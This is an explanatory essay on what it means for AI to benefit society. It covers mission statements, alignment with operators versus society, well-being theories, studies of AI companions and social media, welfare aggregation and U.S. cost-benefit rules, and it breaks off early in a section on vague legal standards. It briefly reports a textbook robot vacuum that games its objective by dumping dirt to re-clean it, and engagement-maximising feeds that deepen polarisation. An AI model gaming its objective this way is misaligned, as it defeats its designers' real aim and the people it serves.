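# Benefiting society as an objective for AI: what it means and who can identify it

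## What does it mean to require that AI benefit society?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising images, writing text and computer programs, or choosing between courses of action. Many companies, governments and researchers hold that AI should benefit society, and some leading AI firms have made this their official purpose. They seldom say what would count as success. Defining success takes some welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares outcomes that help some people and hurt others. It also takes some political theory and law, because someone has to decide on society's behalf and someone has to make developers comply.

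OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its purpose in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as building advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aims to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Companies reword these statements, as Willison showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). Whether the statements bind anyone is a separate question.

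These differences in wording would matter in practice. A project that burdens people alive today to benefit their grandchildren could satisfy Anthropic's version. "All of humanity" seems to require that no one be made worse off, or perhaps only that no one be left out, which is a different demand.

Governments use much the same language. Ninety countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund have endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration opens with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Governments that disagree on so much are unlikely to have endorsed a sentence that ruled much out, and the schemes that accompany the declaration are voluntary.

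### Where the aim came from

The aim of making AI benefit society took its present form between 2015 and 2017. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), AI researchers had until then worked mostly on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose. A panel of the field's main professional society discussed AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009, but few researchers treated social benefit as a research topic in itself.

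The change came with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January of that year, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed, including three co-founders of DeepMind, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The signatories asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That December, Sutskever helped launch OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit whose goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders argued that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on that goal.

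Two years later the same institute held a conference at Asilomar in California for leading figures from universities and industry. The organisers collected existing proposals, surveyed the attendees, had small groups discuss the drafts and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The first of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of AI research. Under the fourteenth, AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and under the fifteenth, people should share the resulting prosperity broadly, for the good of all humanity. Under the last, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only in the service of widely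 shared ethical ideals and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The 2015 gloss requires a system to do what "we" want, without defining "we". The Asilomar wording concerns how widely the benefits are shared, but its aims can conflict. A technology that helped nine people in ten and impoverished the tenth might well benefit "as many people as possible" while failing to benefit all. The 90% vote did not resolve this tension. It is good evidence that one group of specialists could accept the wording, but weak evidence that they understood it the same way.

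The label "AI for social good" then spread faster than any test for applying it. Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, looked at how universities, conferences and companies were using it and found that a project usually earned the name from its topic, such as health, poverty or the climate. One of his examples is a crime prediction project in a university's AI for Social Good programme, which a critic, Green, judged to reinforce oppressive policing. Whether or not Green was right, the label could not settle whether the project did good. The habit of assuming benefit has reached legislatures too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the United States Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and describes witnesses who treated AI's benefits as a universal good, largely without asking whether a small group might collect most of them.

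### Objectives and mandates

An AI system's objective is what its makers build or train it to achieve, often expressed as a quantity to maximize. For example, a social media feed might rank posts by predicted clicks. The system gathers candidate posts for each user, estimates from past behaviour how likely the user is to click on each, and puts the likeliest at the top. It then records the actual clicks, and training on those records makes later estimates more accurate.

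Suppose a feed has room for two of these three posts: an angry rumour with a click probability of 0.12, a friend's photograph at 0.07 and a flood warning from the local council at 0.01. The feed shows the rumour and the photograph, for an expected 0.19 clicks. Replacing the photograph with the warning would cut that to 0.13. The calculation doesn't include whether the rumour is true or whether the user's street is about to flood.

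An objective of this kind is exact but may still be the wrong one. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have specified a clean floor. Russell and colleagues use the example to show the limit of what engineers can prove about a system. A proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof may still not be beneficial, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Engineers cannot prove that ψ is the right requirement, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. For example, a proof that the feed above maximises predicted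 clicks would not show whether people are better off for using it.

A mandate is an instruction from a government, board or other authority that AI must serve a stated aim, such as "Feeds must serve the public." Computers can't carry out such an instruction directly, so someone has to translate it into objectives, rules or budgets. Engineers might change a feed's objective, a regulator might forbid certain kinds of personal profiling, and a ministry might pay for a public alternative.

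Each translation requires choices that the mandate leaves open. Suppose the engineers score every post by its click probability minus λ times the probability that a reader will report it as misleading, where they choose the number λ (lambda). Suppose also that the rumour's report probability is 0.08 and the photograph's is zero. If λ is 0.5, the rumour scores 0.08 and still beats the photograph's 0.07. If λ is 1, the rumour scores 0.04 and drops to second place. Two teams could follow the same mandate in good faith and produce different feeds, and the flood warning comes last in both.

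The same gap exists in national policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) breaks "societal benefit" into three scorable parts: whether a policy identifies areas where AI could do significant good, offers incentives such as grants, and provides for measuring the effects. A government that did all this thoroughly would have translated its mandate but could still have picked the wrong areas. Budgets raise the same difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation, which has the same mission as the company, has begun with programmes on curing diseases, on resilience to AI's risks, and on civil society and philanthropy. These are reasonable choices, but nobody could have deduced them from "benefits all of humanity", a phrase that could also justify starting with schooling or cheap energy.

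### Direct and social alignment

Researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, pointed out that many definitions refer to "our" goals or "human" interests without saying which humans. In their terms, a system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

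Direct alignment is already difficult because it can fail at any of three steps. The operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. If a user says "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother Jonathan, and his phone assistant calls his boss, the failure is at the second step.

Two examples from Korinek and Balwit show why direct alignment is not enough. In both, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it sharply increases political polarisation. In the first, this dismays him. He specified his goal too narrowly, so direct alignment has failed, and a better specification might fix the problem. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. The system is doing exactly what he wants, and the people it harms include many who never chose it. The software and the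 damage can be identical in both cases, but the operator's attitude changes the remedy. Better engineering can't help in the second case, because the system already works as intended, and making it follow its operator more closely would make things worse.

Economists call the polarisation an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Korinek and Balwit list others: surveillance that intrudes on privacy, unfair discrimination against job applicants, and automation that lowers the wages of workers who had no part in the decision to automate. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits the world far more than its developer. Moore adds costs from earlier in production, such as the carbon emitted in training a model and the poorly paid labour of labelling its data, and concludes that anyone who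 calls a project good should show that it is still good after subtracting these costs.

Social alignment does not require reducing such harms to zero. Suppose a change to the feed earns the platform £1 million but does £3 million of damage to everyone else. The platform has reason to make the change, although society has reason to prevent it. A tax equal to the damage would align their interests, because the platform would then lose £2 million by going ahead. If the damage were only £400,000, the platform would pay the tax and proceed, and on this reckoning it should. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes and subsidies, along with bans on the worst uses, minimum standards and informal pressure from customers and employees. They also propose impact assessments like those done before a motorway or an airport is built, since operators may not know what harm they are doing and may have little incentive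 to find out. The right tax is easy to calculate once the damage is known, but it is much less clear how a regulator would put a figure on the damage, particularly for something like polarisation, which has no market price.

A kinder operator would not remove the difficulty either. Korinek and Balwit consider a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for everyone's good. Direct and social alignment coincide as long as she is right about what society wants. But if she is mistaken, or if society changes its mind, she becomes in effect a dictator, and nothing corrects her without some democratic process.

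### Three separate questions

Requiring that AI benefit society raises at least three questions. What does it mean to benefit society? Who, if anyone, could identify the kinds of AI that would do so? Would the people who control AI pursue those kinds if they knew what they were? Debates about AI policy often confuse these questions, treating evidence of a company's good intentions as evidence that it knows what to do, or a government's authority to act as the knowledge to act well.

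An episode from the history of medicine illustrates the difference between them. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in difficult births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, recount how the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding it in bags and under surgical drapes. Other doctors resorted to caesarean sections, which often killed the mother, or to breaking her pubic bone. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn finally published a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were becoming standard practice.

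Hardly anyone in that century would have disputed what benefit meant in a delivery room, but this agreement did not give doctors forceps. Doctors who would gladly have used them did not know about them, and the family who did, sometimes working in the same city, would not share them. Women died as a result. Private control does not always lead to secrecy, however. When the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company chose an open patent that let its competitors use the design without royalties.

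Forceps and seat belts are easy cases, since a doctor or a crash investigator can see fairly soon whether the device worked. The effects of a general-purpose technology such as AI are more diffuse, and people disagree about whether some of them are benefits. The first two questions are therefore harder to answer for AI, and there is no obvious reason the third should be easier.

Even the forceps example leaves part of the first question open, because the Chamberlens might have replied that inventors deserve a reward. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from having an opportunity to benefit or a say in how the technology is run. They accept that inventors may be owed more than others and reject only the claim to exclusive benefit. They do not settle how much each person is due, and they treat how to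 deliver it as an empirical question whose answer depends on the technology.

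## What counts as a benefit, and how are some people's gains weighed against others' losses?

Judging whether an AI system benefits society requires a view of what makes a person's life go better and a way to combine the effects on many people when some gain and others lose. Philosophers have done most of the work on the first problem, and welfare economists have done most of the work on the second. Neither group has reached agreement, and their disagreements can change whether a product used by millions of people counts as beneficial.

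### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not what is useful to her as a means or what makes her morally admirable. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three types. Most later writers have used his division, but *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* criticises it and offers a more expansive one.

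On hedonist theories, a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. This view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who never enjoyed it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked it by imagining a machine that gives its user whatever experiences she values most. She seems to write a great novel or bring about world peace, and she never learns that neither happened. Many people say they would not plug in for life, so they apparently care about what they do as well as how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the hedonist reply that people who value reading or friendship for its own sake get more pleasure from it than people who aim at pleasure directly. A hedonist can therefore explain the reluctance to plug in, and even approve of it.

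On desire theories, a person is better off the more she gets of what she wants. The would-be novelist wants to write a novel, so the machine does not benefit her. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare, while choices are visible and money gives a scale for them. If someone would pay £20 for a subscription that costs £12, an economist can record a gain of £8 without asking how she feels. But some desires seem worthless. Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, and causes severe suffering in anyone who then goes without. The drug is free and never runs out. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy thousands of strong desires, but it is hard to believe she will be better off.

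Desire theorists have tried giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or asking what a person would want if she knew all the facts. Either change handles the case of the addictive drug, since hardly anyone wants to be an addict. Harder cases remain, such as one John Rawls made famous, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

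According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Critics call this elitist. Defenders can reply that the list may include autonomy, the informed running of one's own life, and that a theory of what is good for people does not justify forcing it on them. The second reply works less well for engineers than for philosophers. The designer of a chatbot that talks to someone every night has to make it encourage something, so she can't hold a view about friendship and leave people alone, as a philosopher can.

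### An AI companion judged three ways

Suppose a man spends an hour every evening with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. He enjoys the conversations, would not give them up for less than $100 a month, and sees his friends half as often as before. A hedonist would say the app is good for him if he enjoys these evenings more than the ones they replaced. A desire theorist would say it is good for him unless, thinking about his life as a whole, he also wants to be someone with close friends. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would probably conclude that he is worse off, even if he is content and has no regrets.

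Research on real AI companions doesn't settle the matter, partly because each team has measured something different. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion, in a single session and over a longer period, and found that they felt less lonely afterward. On a hedonist view, that relief is a benefit, at least while it lasts.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how such feelings change with use. They altered the internal workings of an open AI model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant showing personality, simulating emotion and signalling interest in the user. In one randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.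 In a second, 1,506 people talked to it once. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the less relationship-seeking ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the four weeks, users became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

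Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a milder version of what happens with Parfit's drug. If benefit were measured by demand, the product would appear to improve every week. However, the trial lasted only a month and the researchers assigned people to the chatbots, so it provides little evidence about users who seek out a companion because they are isolated.

For those users, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The effect is small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.02 standard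 deviations lower on well-being through reduced in-person contact. The effect is also uncertain, because chatbot use and in-person contact were measured in the same survey, and lonely people may turn to chatbots. The well-being questionnaire covers social as well as psychological thriving, so someone with fewer relationships may score lower partly because it treats relationships as part of a good life. An objective list theorist would approve of counting relationships this way, but a hedonist would object.

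Researchers at the leading AI companies know about these disputes. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They list what researchers usually include in flourishing: health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships. They don't settle on one conception, because a system with hidden values that nudges people towards them "for their own good" would be paternalistic. They would let users and communities choose instead. The man with the companion could ask it to send him out to see his friends on Fridays, and it would then hold him to his own considered goals.

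This is a sensible way to design a companion. In practice it comes close to the whole-life version of the desire theory, although Laukkonen and colleagues reject satisfying preferences without asking whether they are appropriate. It also works only for effects on the person choosing. The man can authorise the app to manage his evenings, but he can't consent on behalf of the friends who miss him.

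### Who counts, and compared with what

Suppose translation software saves buyers in one country £5 million a year and costs translators abroad £6 million in lost earnings. A government that counts only its own residents records a gain of £5 million, while one that counts everyone records a net loss of £1 million. The totals differ only because the governments count different people, and they may agree completely about what well-being is.

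Future people raise the same problem, and they also can't reveal their preferences by buying anything. A data centre that runs on gas benefits today's users but leaves some of its climate harm to people not yet born, so the total depends on how much weight the analyst gives to later harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one account of well-being applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. If an AI system lets a farmer keep more hens in each barn and cuts the price of eggs, a hedonist who accepts this view has to subtract the hens' suffering from the benefit, while someone who looks only at what customers will pay leaves it out.

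The verdict depends just as much on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare the outcome with. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor and its maths scores rise by 4 points. If scores would have risen by 3 points anyway, the tutor added 1. If the same money could have paid for human tutors who would have raised scores by 6, the school is 2 points worse off than it could have been. All three comparisons are legitimate, but vendors will usually report the first.

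Sandra Wachter, a scholar of technology governance, argues in Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* that governments justify weaker regulation of AI by the innovation it will bring. She says they never work out what they give up, such as people's access to legal recourse when AI harms them. Because she considers gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, an insufficient measure of social value, she wants companies that seek subsidies to predict measurable gains in happiness and well-being and to answer for the results. Her proposal would force officials to be explicit about what they expected. They would still have to choose a baseline for each prediction, and a ministry that scored companies on reported happiness would be adopting something close to hedonism.

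### What people demand to leave, and how they fare

Social media feeds show clearly why these choices matter, because economists have measured the same products in several ways. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180. Economists would usually take this to mean that the typical user got at least $100 of benefit a month from Facebook, for free.

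The researchers then took the users who would accept about $100 or less, paid a random subset to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with the rest. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and they watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the payments stopped, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it.

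People demanded a substantial sum to give up Facebook but felt a little better without it, so it is valuable by the first measure and slightly harmful by the second. An objective list theorist would have to weigh the lost knowledge against the extra time with friends. The sum users demanded fell afterwards, which suggests that some had been overestimating what Facebook did for them. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the keenest users, who were left out of the comparison because they wanted more than $100.

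Habit and misjudgement are not the only possible explanations. Someone may be right that she would suffer if she left a platform while all her friends stayed, and still wish that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed an experiment to detect this. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and asked the users of TikTok and Instagram three questions:

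- How much would you need to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
- How much would you need if we also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate for money?
- How much would you pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate, including you?

The answers had consequences. For the first question, for example, the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose stated price was at or below it. A student who overstated her price risked missing an offer she would have liked, and one who understated it risked having to leave for too little, so students did best by stating their true price. The researchers promised to carry out the campus-wide deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students.

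On average, TikTok users had to be paid $55 to leave the platform by themselves, and Instagram users $47. If others were leaving too, the averages fell to $39 and $37, as one would expect if the platforms are more useful when friends are on them. But users were willing to pay an average of $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for this.

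Simple algebra shows how the same person can give both answers. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to someone of using the platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off. Set *u*(0, 0), the value of a world without the platform, at zero. Economists usually measure consumer surplus as *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), the value of using the platform rather than staying off while others use it. The value of the platform's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which equals *u*(1, *X*). For the average TikTok user, the first quantity is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) must be about −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, she is $24 worse off using it and $79 worse off staying off while others use it, so she uses it. The calculation is rough, because the deactivation would have covered only the participating students, but it shows how a rational person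 with no bad habits can pay to keep a product that has made her life worse.

To check whether the students just disliked technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with navigation apps. The average value of the apps' existence stayed well above zero. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they report that 83% of non-users would pay to be rid of TikTok and 56% to be rid of Instagram, even higher shares than among users. Among users who wished the platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

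The result has limits. The participants were all students, and only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month's deactivation on campus. Students may like a month's break shared with classmates for its own sake. For Instagram, the survey answers and the payments are closer together, and the average amounts are small. The experiment shows that the usual measure of consumer surplus can have the wrong sign, but how often it does outside American colleges is still unknown.

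### The consumer surplus of generative AI

The best-known estimate of what generative AI is worth to the public also uses the ordinary measure. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one month for a sum of money. Each person was offered one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. A year earlier, the companies' worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was about $14 billion, so most of the value seems to go to users.

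The measured benefit is unevenly distributed. Half of users would have given up the tools for a month for about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. That 12% must account for at least $60 of the $124.50 average, or roughly half of it. Their true share could be larger because the calculation stops at $500.

Nguyen, one of the five economists, tracks the figure over time on a web page called *What is generative AI worth?* The estimated total for July 2026 is $183 billion, 58% more than a year before. The growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

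These totals leave out the companies' profits and every effect on anyone other than the person who answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of science among the effects they do not count. A translator who has lost most of her work to AI may still want $50 to give up her chatbot for a month, and the total includes that $50 but not her lost income. The economists also asked people only about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student who uses AI because her classmates do, and who would rather nobody did, could give the same answer as one who loves it. Unlike in the TikTok study, no money changed hands, so people may have exaggerated. Other omissions could make the total too low, since better science would benefit people who never use a chatbot. The $183 billion is a fair estimate of what users would miss, but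 not of the net effect on society.

### Adding up gains and losses

Even with a perfect measure of each person's gain or loss, someone still has to combine them. The least controversial rule is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Almost no large technological change meets this standard, so in the late 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

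A social welfare function is a more general rule that combines the well-being of many people into one ranking of outcomes. The economist Maximilian Kasy, among others, judges AI by such a function. Functions differ in how much weight they give to an extra pound for a rich person compared with a poor one. In a hypothetical economy, one owner earns 200 and nine workers earn 40 each. The government can encourage one of three kinds of AI. Option A automates work, which raises the owner's income and pushes two workers into worse jobs. Option B gives every worker a modestly useful tool. Option C makes eight workers much more productive and devalues the skill of the ninth.

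| | Owner | Workers | Change in total income | Change in sum of logarithms | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | nine at 40 | – | – | 40 |
| A | 320 | seven at 40, two at 25 | +90 | −0.47 | 25 |
| B | 200 | nine at 45 | +45 | +1.06 | 45 |
| C | 200 | eight at 50, one at 35 | +75 | +1.65 | 35 |

Someone who cares about total income will choose A. A also passes the compensation test, because the owner gains 120 and the two workers lose 30 between them, so she could repay them and keep 90.

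Someone who adds up the logarithms of incomes will choose C. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal amounts, so a 10% raise counts the same for the owner as for a worker, and an extra pound counts five times as much at an income of 40 as at 200. Under option A, the owner's rise from 200 to 320 multiplies her income by 1.6, and each worker's fall from 40 to 25 multiplies his by 0.625. Since 1.6 × 0.625 = 1, the owner's gain cancels one worker's loss, and the second worker's loss lowers the total by 0.47.

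Someone who judges the options by how the worst-off person fares, an approach often traced to Rawls, will choose B, the only option that leaves nobody below 40.

Each choice faces a serious objection. The case for A depends on treating the owner's hundredth extra pound as equal in value to a pound a worker needs for groceries. The worst-off rule gives no weight to anyone but the poorest person, so its supporter would still choose B if C raised eight workers to 500 and left the ninth at 44. The logarithm is a compromise, but nothing in the economy of ten people shows that an extra pound should count exactly five times as much for a worker as for the owner. All three rules also ignore who the losers are, whether they agreed and whether they had a right to what they lost, and all three treat income as a stand-in for well-being, which the social media studies give some reason to doubt.

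Whether anyone pays the compensation matters more than the choice of rule. Suppose the government chooses A, taxes away the owner's extra 120 and shares it out so that every worker has 50. The owner is back at 200, nobody is worse off than under B or C, and most people are better off than under B. This is the strongest argument for choosing the technology that produces the most and redistributing later. The argument holds only if the tax wastes little, because the total under A exceeds the total under C by only 15, and if the government actually imposes it. Without the transfer, the two workers have nothing to live on.

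Another weakness of the compensation test is that its result can depend on the starting point. Suppose a data centre is worth £5 million to its operator. Residents would want £8 million to put up with the noise, but if the centre were already there, they could raise only £3 million to have it closed. Building the centre fails the test because the operator couldn't compensate the residents, but once it is built, closing it also fails because the residents couldn't compensate the operator. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can also both pass the test.

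### Arrow's theorem

If experts can't agree on a social welfare function, it is tempting to derive one from what people themselves prefer. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to this. He assumed that the only thing one knows about each person is the order in which she ranks the options, and looked for a rule that would turn those rankings into a consistent ranking for society. He set four conditions:

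- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too.
- Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all four. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three committee members are choosing whether AI funding should go first to health, schools or energy. One ranks them in that order, another ranks schools, energy, health, and the third ranks energy, health, schools. A majority then prefers health to schools, a majority prefers schools to energy, and a majority prefers energy to health.

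A points system avoids such circles but breaks the third condition. For example, each member's top choice might get two points and her second choice one. If three members rank health first, schools second and energy third, while two rank schools first, energy second and health third, schools beat health by 7 points to 6. If those two members then move energy below health, health wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed her mind about whether health ranks above schools.

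Arrow's theorem shows that no mechanical procedure can derive "what society wants" from every possible set of individual rankings while meeting the theorem's conditions. With only two options, majority voting meets all of them. With more options, it still gives consistent results when people's opinions line up along a single scale, as they may when the question is how much to spend, at least if the number of voters is odd. The theorem also doesn't support the idea that all outcomes are equally good, since a change that everyone prefers is still an improvement.

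The economist Amartya Sen gave the most important reply in 1970. He argued that the impossibility arises because Arrow allowed too little information. A ranking shows that the owner prefers A and a worker prefers C, but not that the worker stands to lose his home while the owner would gain a second one. Sen showed that adding the strength of each person's preferences is not enough unless one person's well-being can also be compared with another's. With such comparisons, some rules meet all four conditions, suitably restated, including all three rules in the table.

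Sen's reply defeats the claim that social welfare is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't settle which rule to use for measuring it. The extra information that permits the logarithmic rule also permits ranking outcomes by total welfare or by the welfare of the worst off. Someone still has to decide how to compare a worker's loss with an owner's gain.

### Cost-benefit rules in the United States

Officials who approve regulations usually make these decisions in guidance documents. The U.S. guidance is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Under the 2003 version, which follows the logic of the compensation test, agencies add up dollars of benefit and cost regardless of who receives or bears them, describe the distribution separately, and focus on effects on people in the United States.

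The 2003 version also sets two discount rates, the annual percentages by which analysts reduce future benefits to compare them with money today. One is 7%, based on the return to private investment, and the other is 3%, based on how consumers trade present for future spending. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2% in November 2023, after proposing 1.7% in the April draft. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate declined gradually for effects in the distant future, to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172.

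Small differences in the discount rate greatly change the present value of distant benefits. Preventing $1 million of damage in fifty years is worth about $34,000 today at a discount rate of 7%, $228,000 at 3%, and $372,000 at 2%. The case for a high rate is that money spent on compliance could have earned a return elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for investments within one lifetime, but it is less convincing when the people who pay and the people who benefit belong to different generations, because investors seldom pass their returns on to strangers who are not yet born.

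According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the 2023 revision set out when agencies could consider the effects of their rules on the rest of the world. The revision also let agencies give more weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes. The recommended formula divided a group's income by the national median and raised the result to the power of −1.4. In the ten-person economy above, where the median is 40, the formula gives each worker a weight of 1 and the owner a weight of about 0.11. Under option A, her gain of 120 counts as about 13, which is less than the workers' loss of 30. An agency that used the weights would therefore choose C, while one that added up unweighted dollars would choose A.

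*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the outside economists OMB asked to review the draft, reports that most of the reviewers thought the central changes to discounting, distribution and scope were ill-advised. This is one reviewer's summary of the others' views, but it shows that the reviewers did not all support the revision. A common objection to weights is that taxes and benefits can help poor people at lower cost than regulation can. That is the argument for choosing A and compensating the workers, and its strength depends on how likely the workers are to be compensated. The economist Kenkel, who also submitted criticisms of the draft, thought some of the revisions had modernised the guidance. He said the choice between adding up dollars and using a broader social welfare function was a long-standing question that no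 edition of the circular had settled.

The revision lasted little more than a year. Cordes (2026), another of the reviewers, writes that OMB's final version "was then rescinded in January 2025". President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it and reinstated the 2003 text. The Environmental Protection Agency has since told its staff to use a discount rate in line with the order, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB (2026) issued new rates in March 2026, but they are for decisions such as whether the government should lease or buy, and explicitly do not apply to regulatory analysis. A rule that cost AI developers $300,000 now and prevented $1 million of damage in fifty years would therefore have passed in 2024 but would fail today at either of the restored rates.

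## How vague is "benefits society" once it is written into law and policy?

Circular A-4 at least specifies what American officials should add up, whereas most laws that invoke the good of society give them only a phrase. In her paper *In Search of the Public Interest*, the law professor Jodi Short found "public interest" 1,280 times in the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes. Most of these clauses give an agency power and direct it to act in the public interest without defining the term. Lawyers call this a public interest standard. AI policy now contains similar phrases, which critics call vague. "Vague" can refer to three defects, which need different remedies.

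### Borderline cases, rival meanings and missing tests

A term has borderline cases when people agree on the clear examples but some cases could go either way. The European Union's AI Act lets developers reuse personal data in supervised trials if the system is for "safeguarding substantial public interest" in fields such as health, energy and transport. A system that detects cancer qualifies and a fantasy football adviser doesn't, but an app that warns hay fever sufferers about pollen might or might not. Borderline cases are the mildest defect, because regulators and courts can settle them one at a time.

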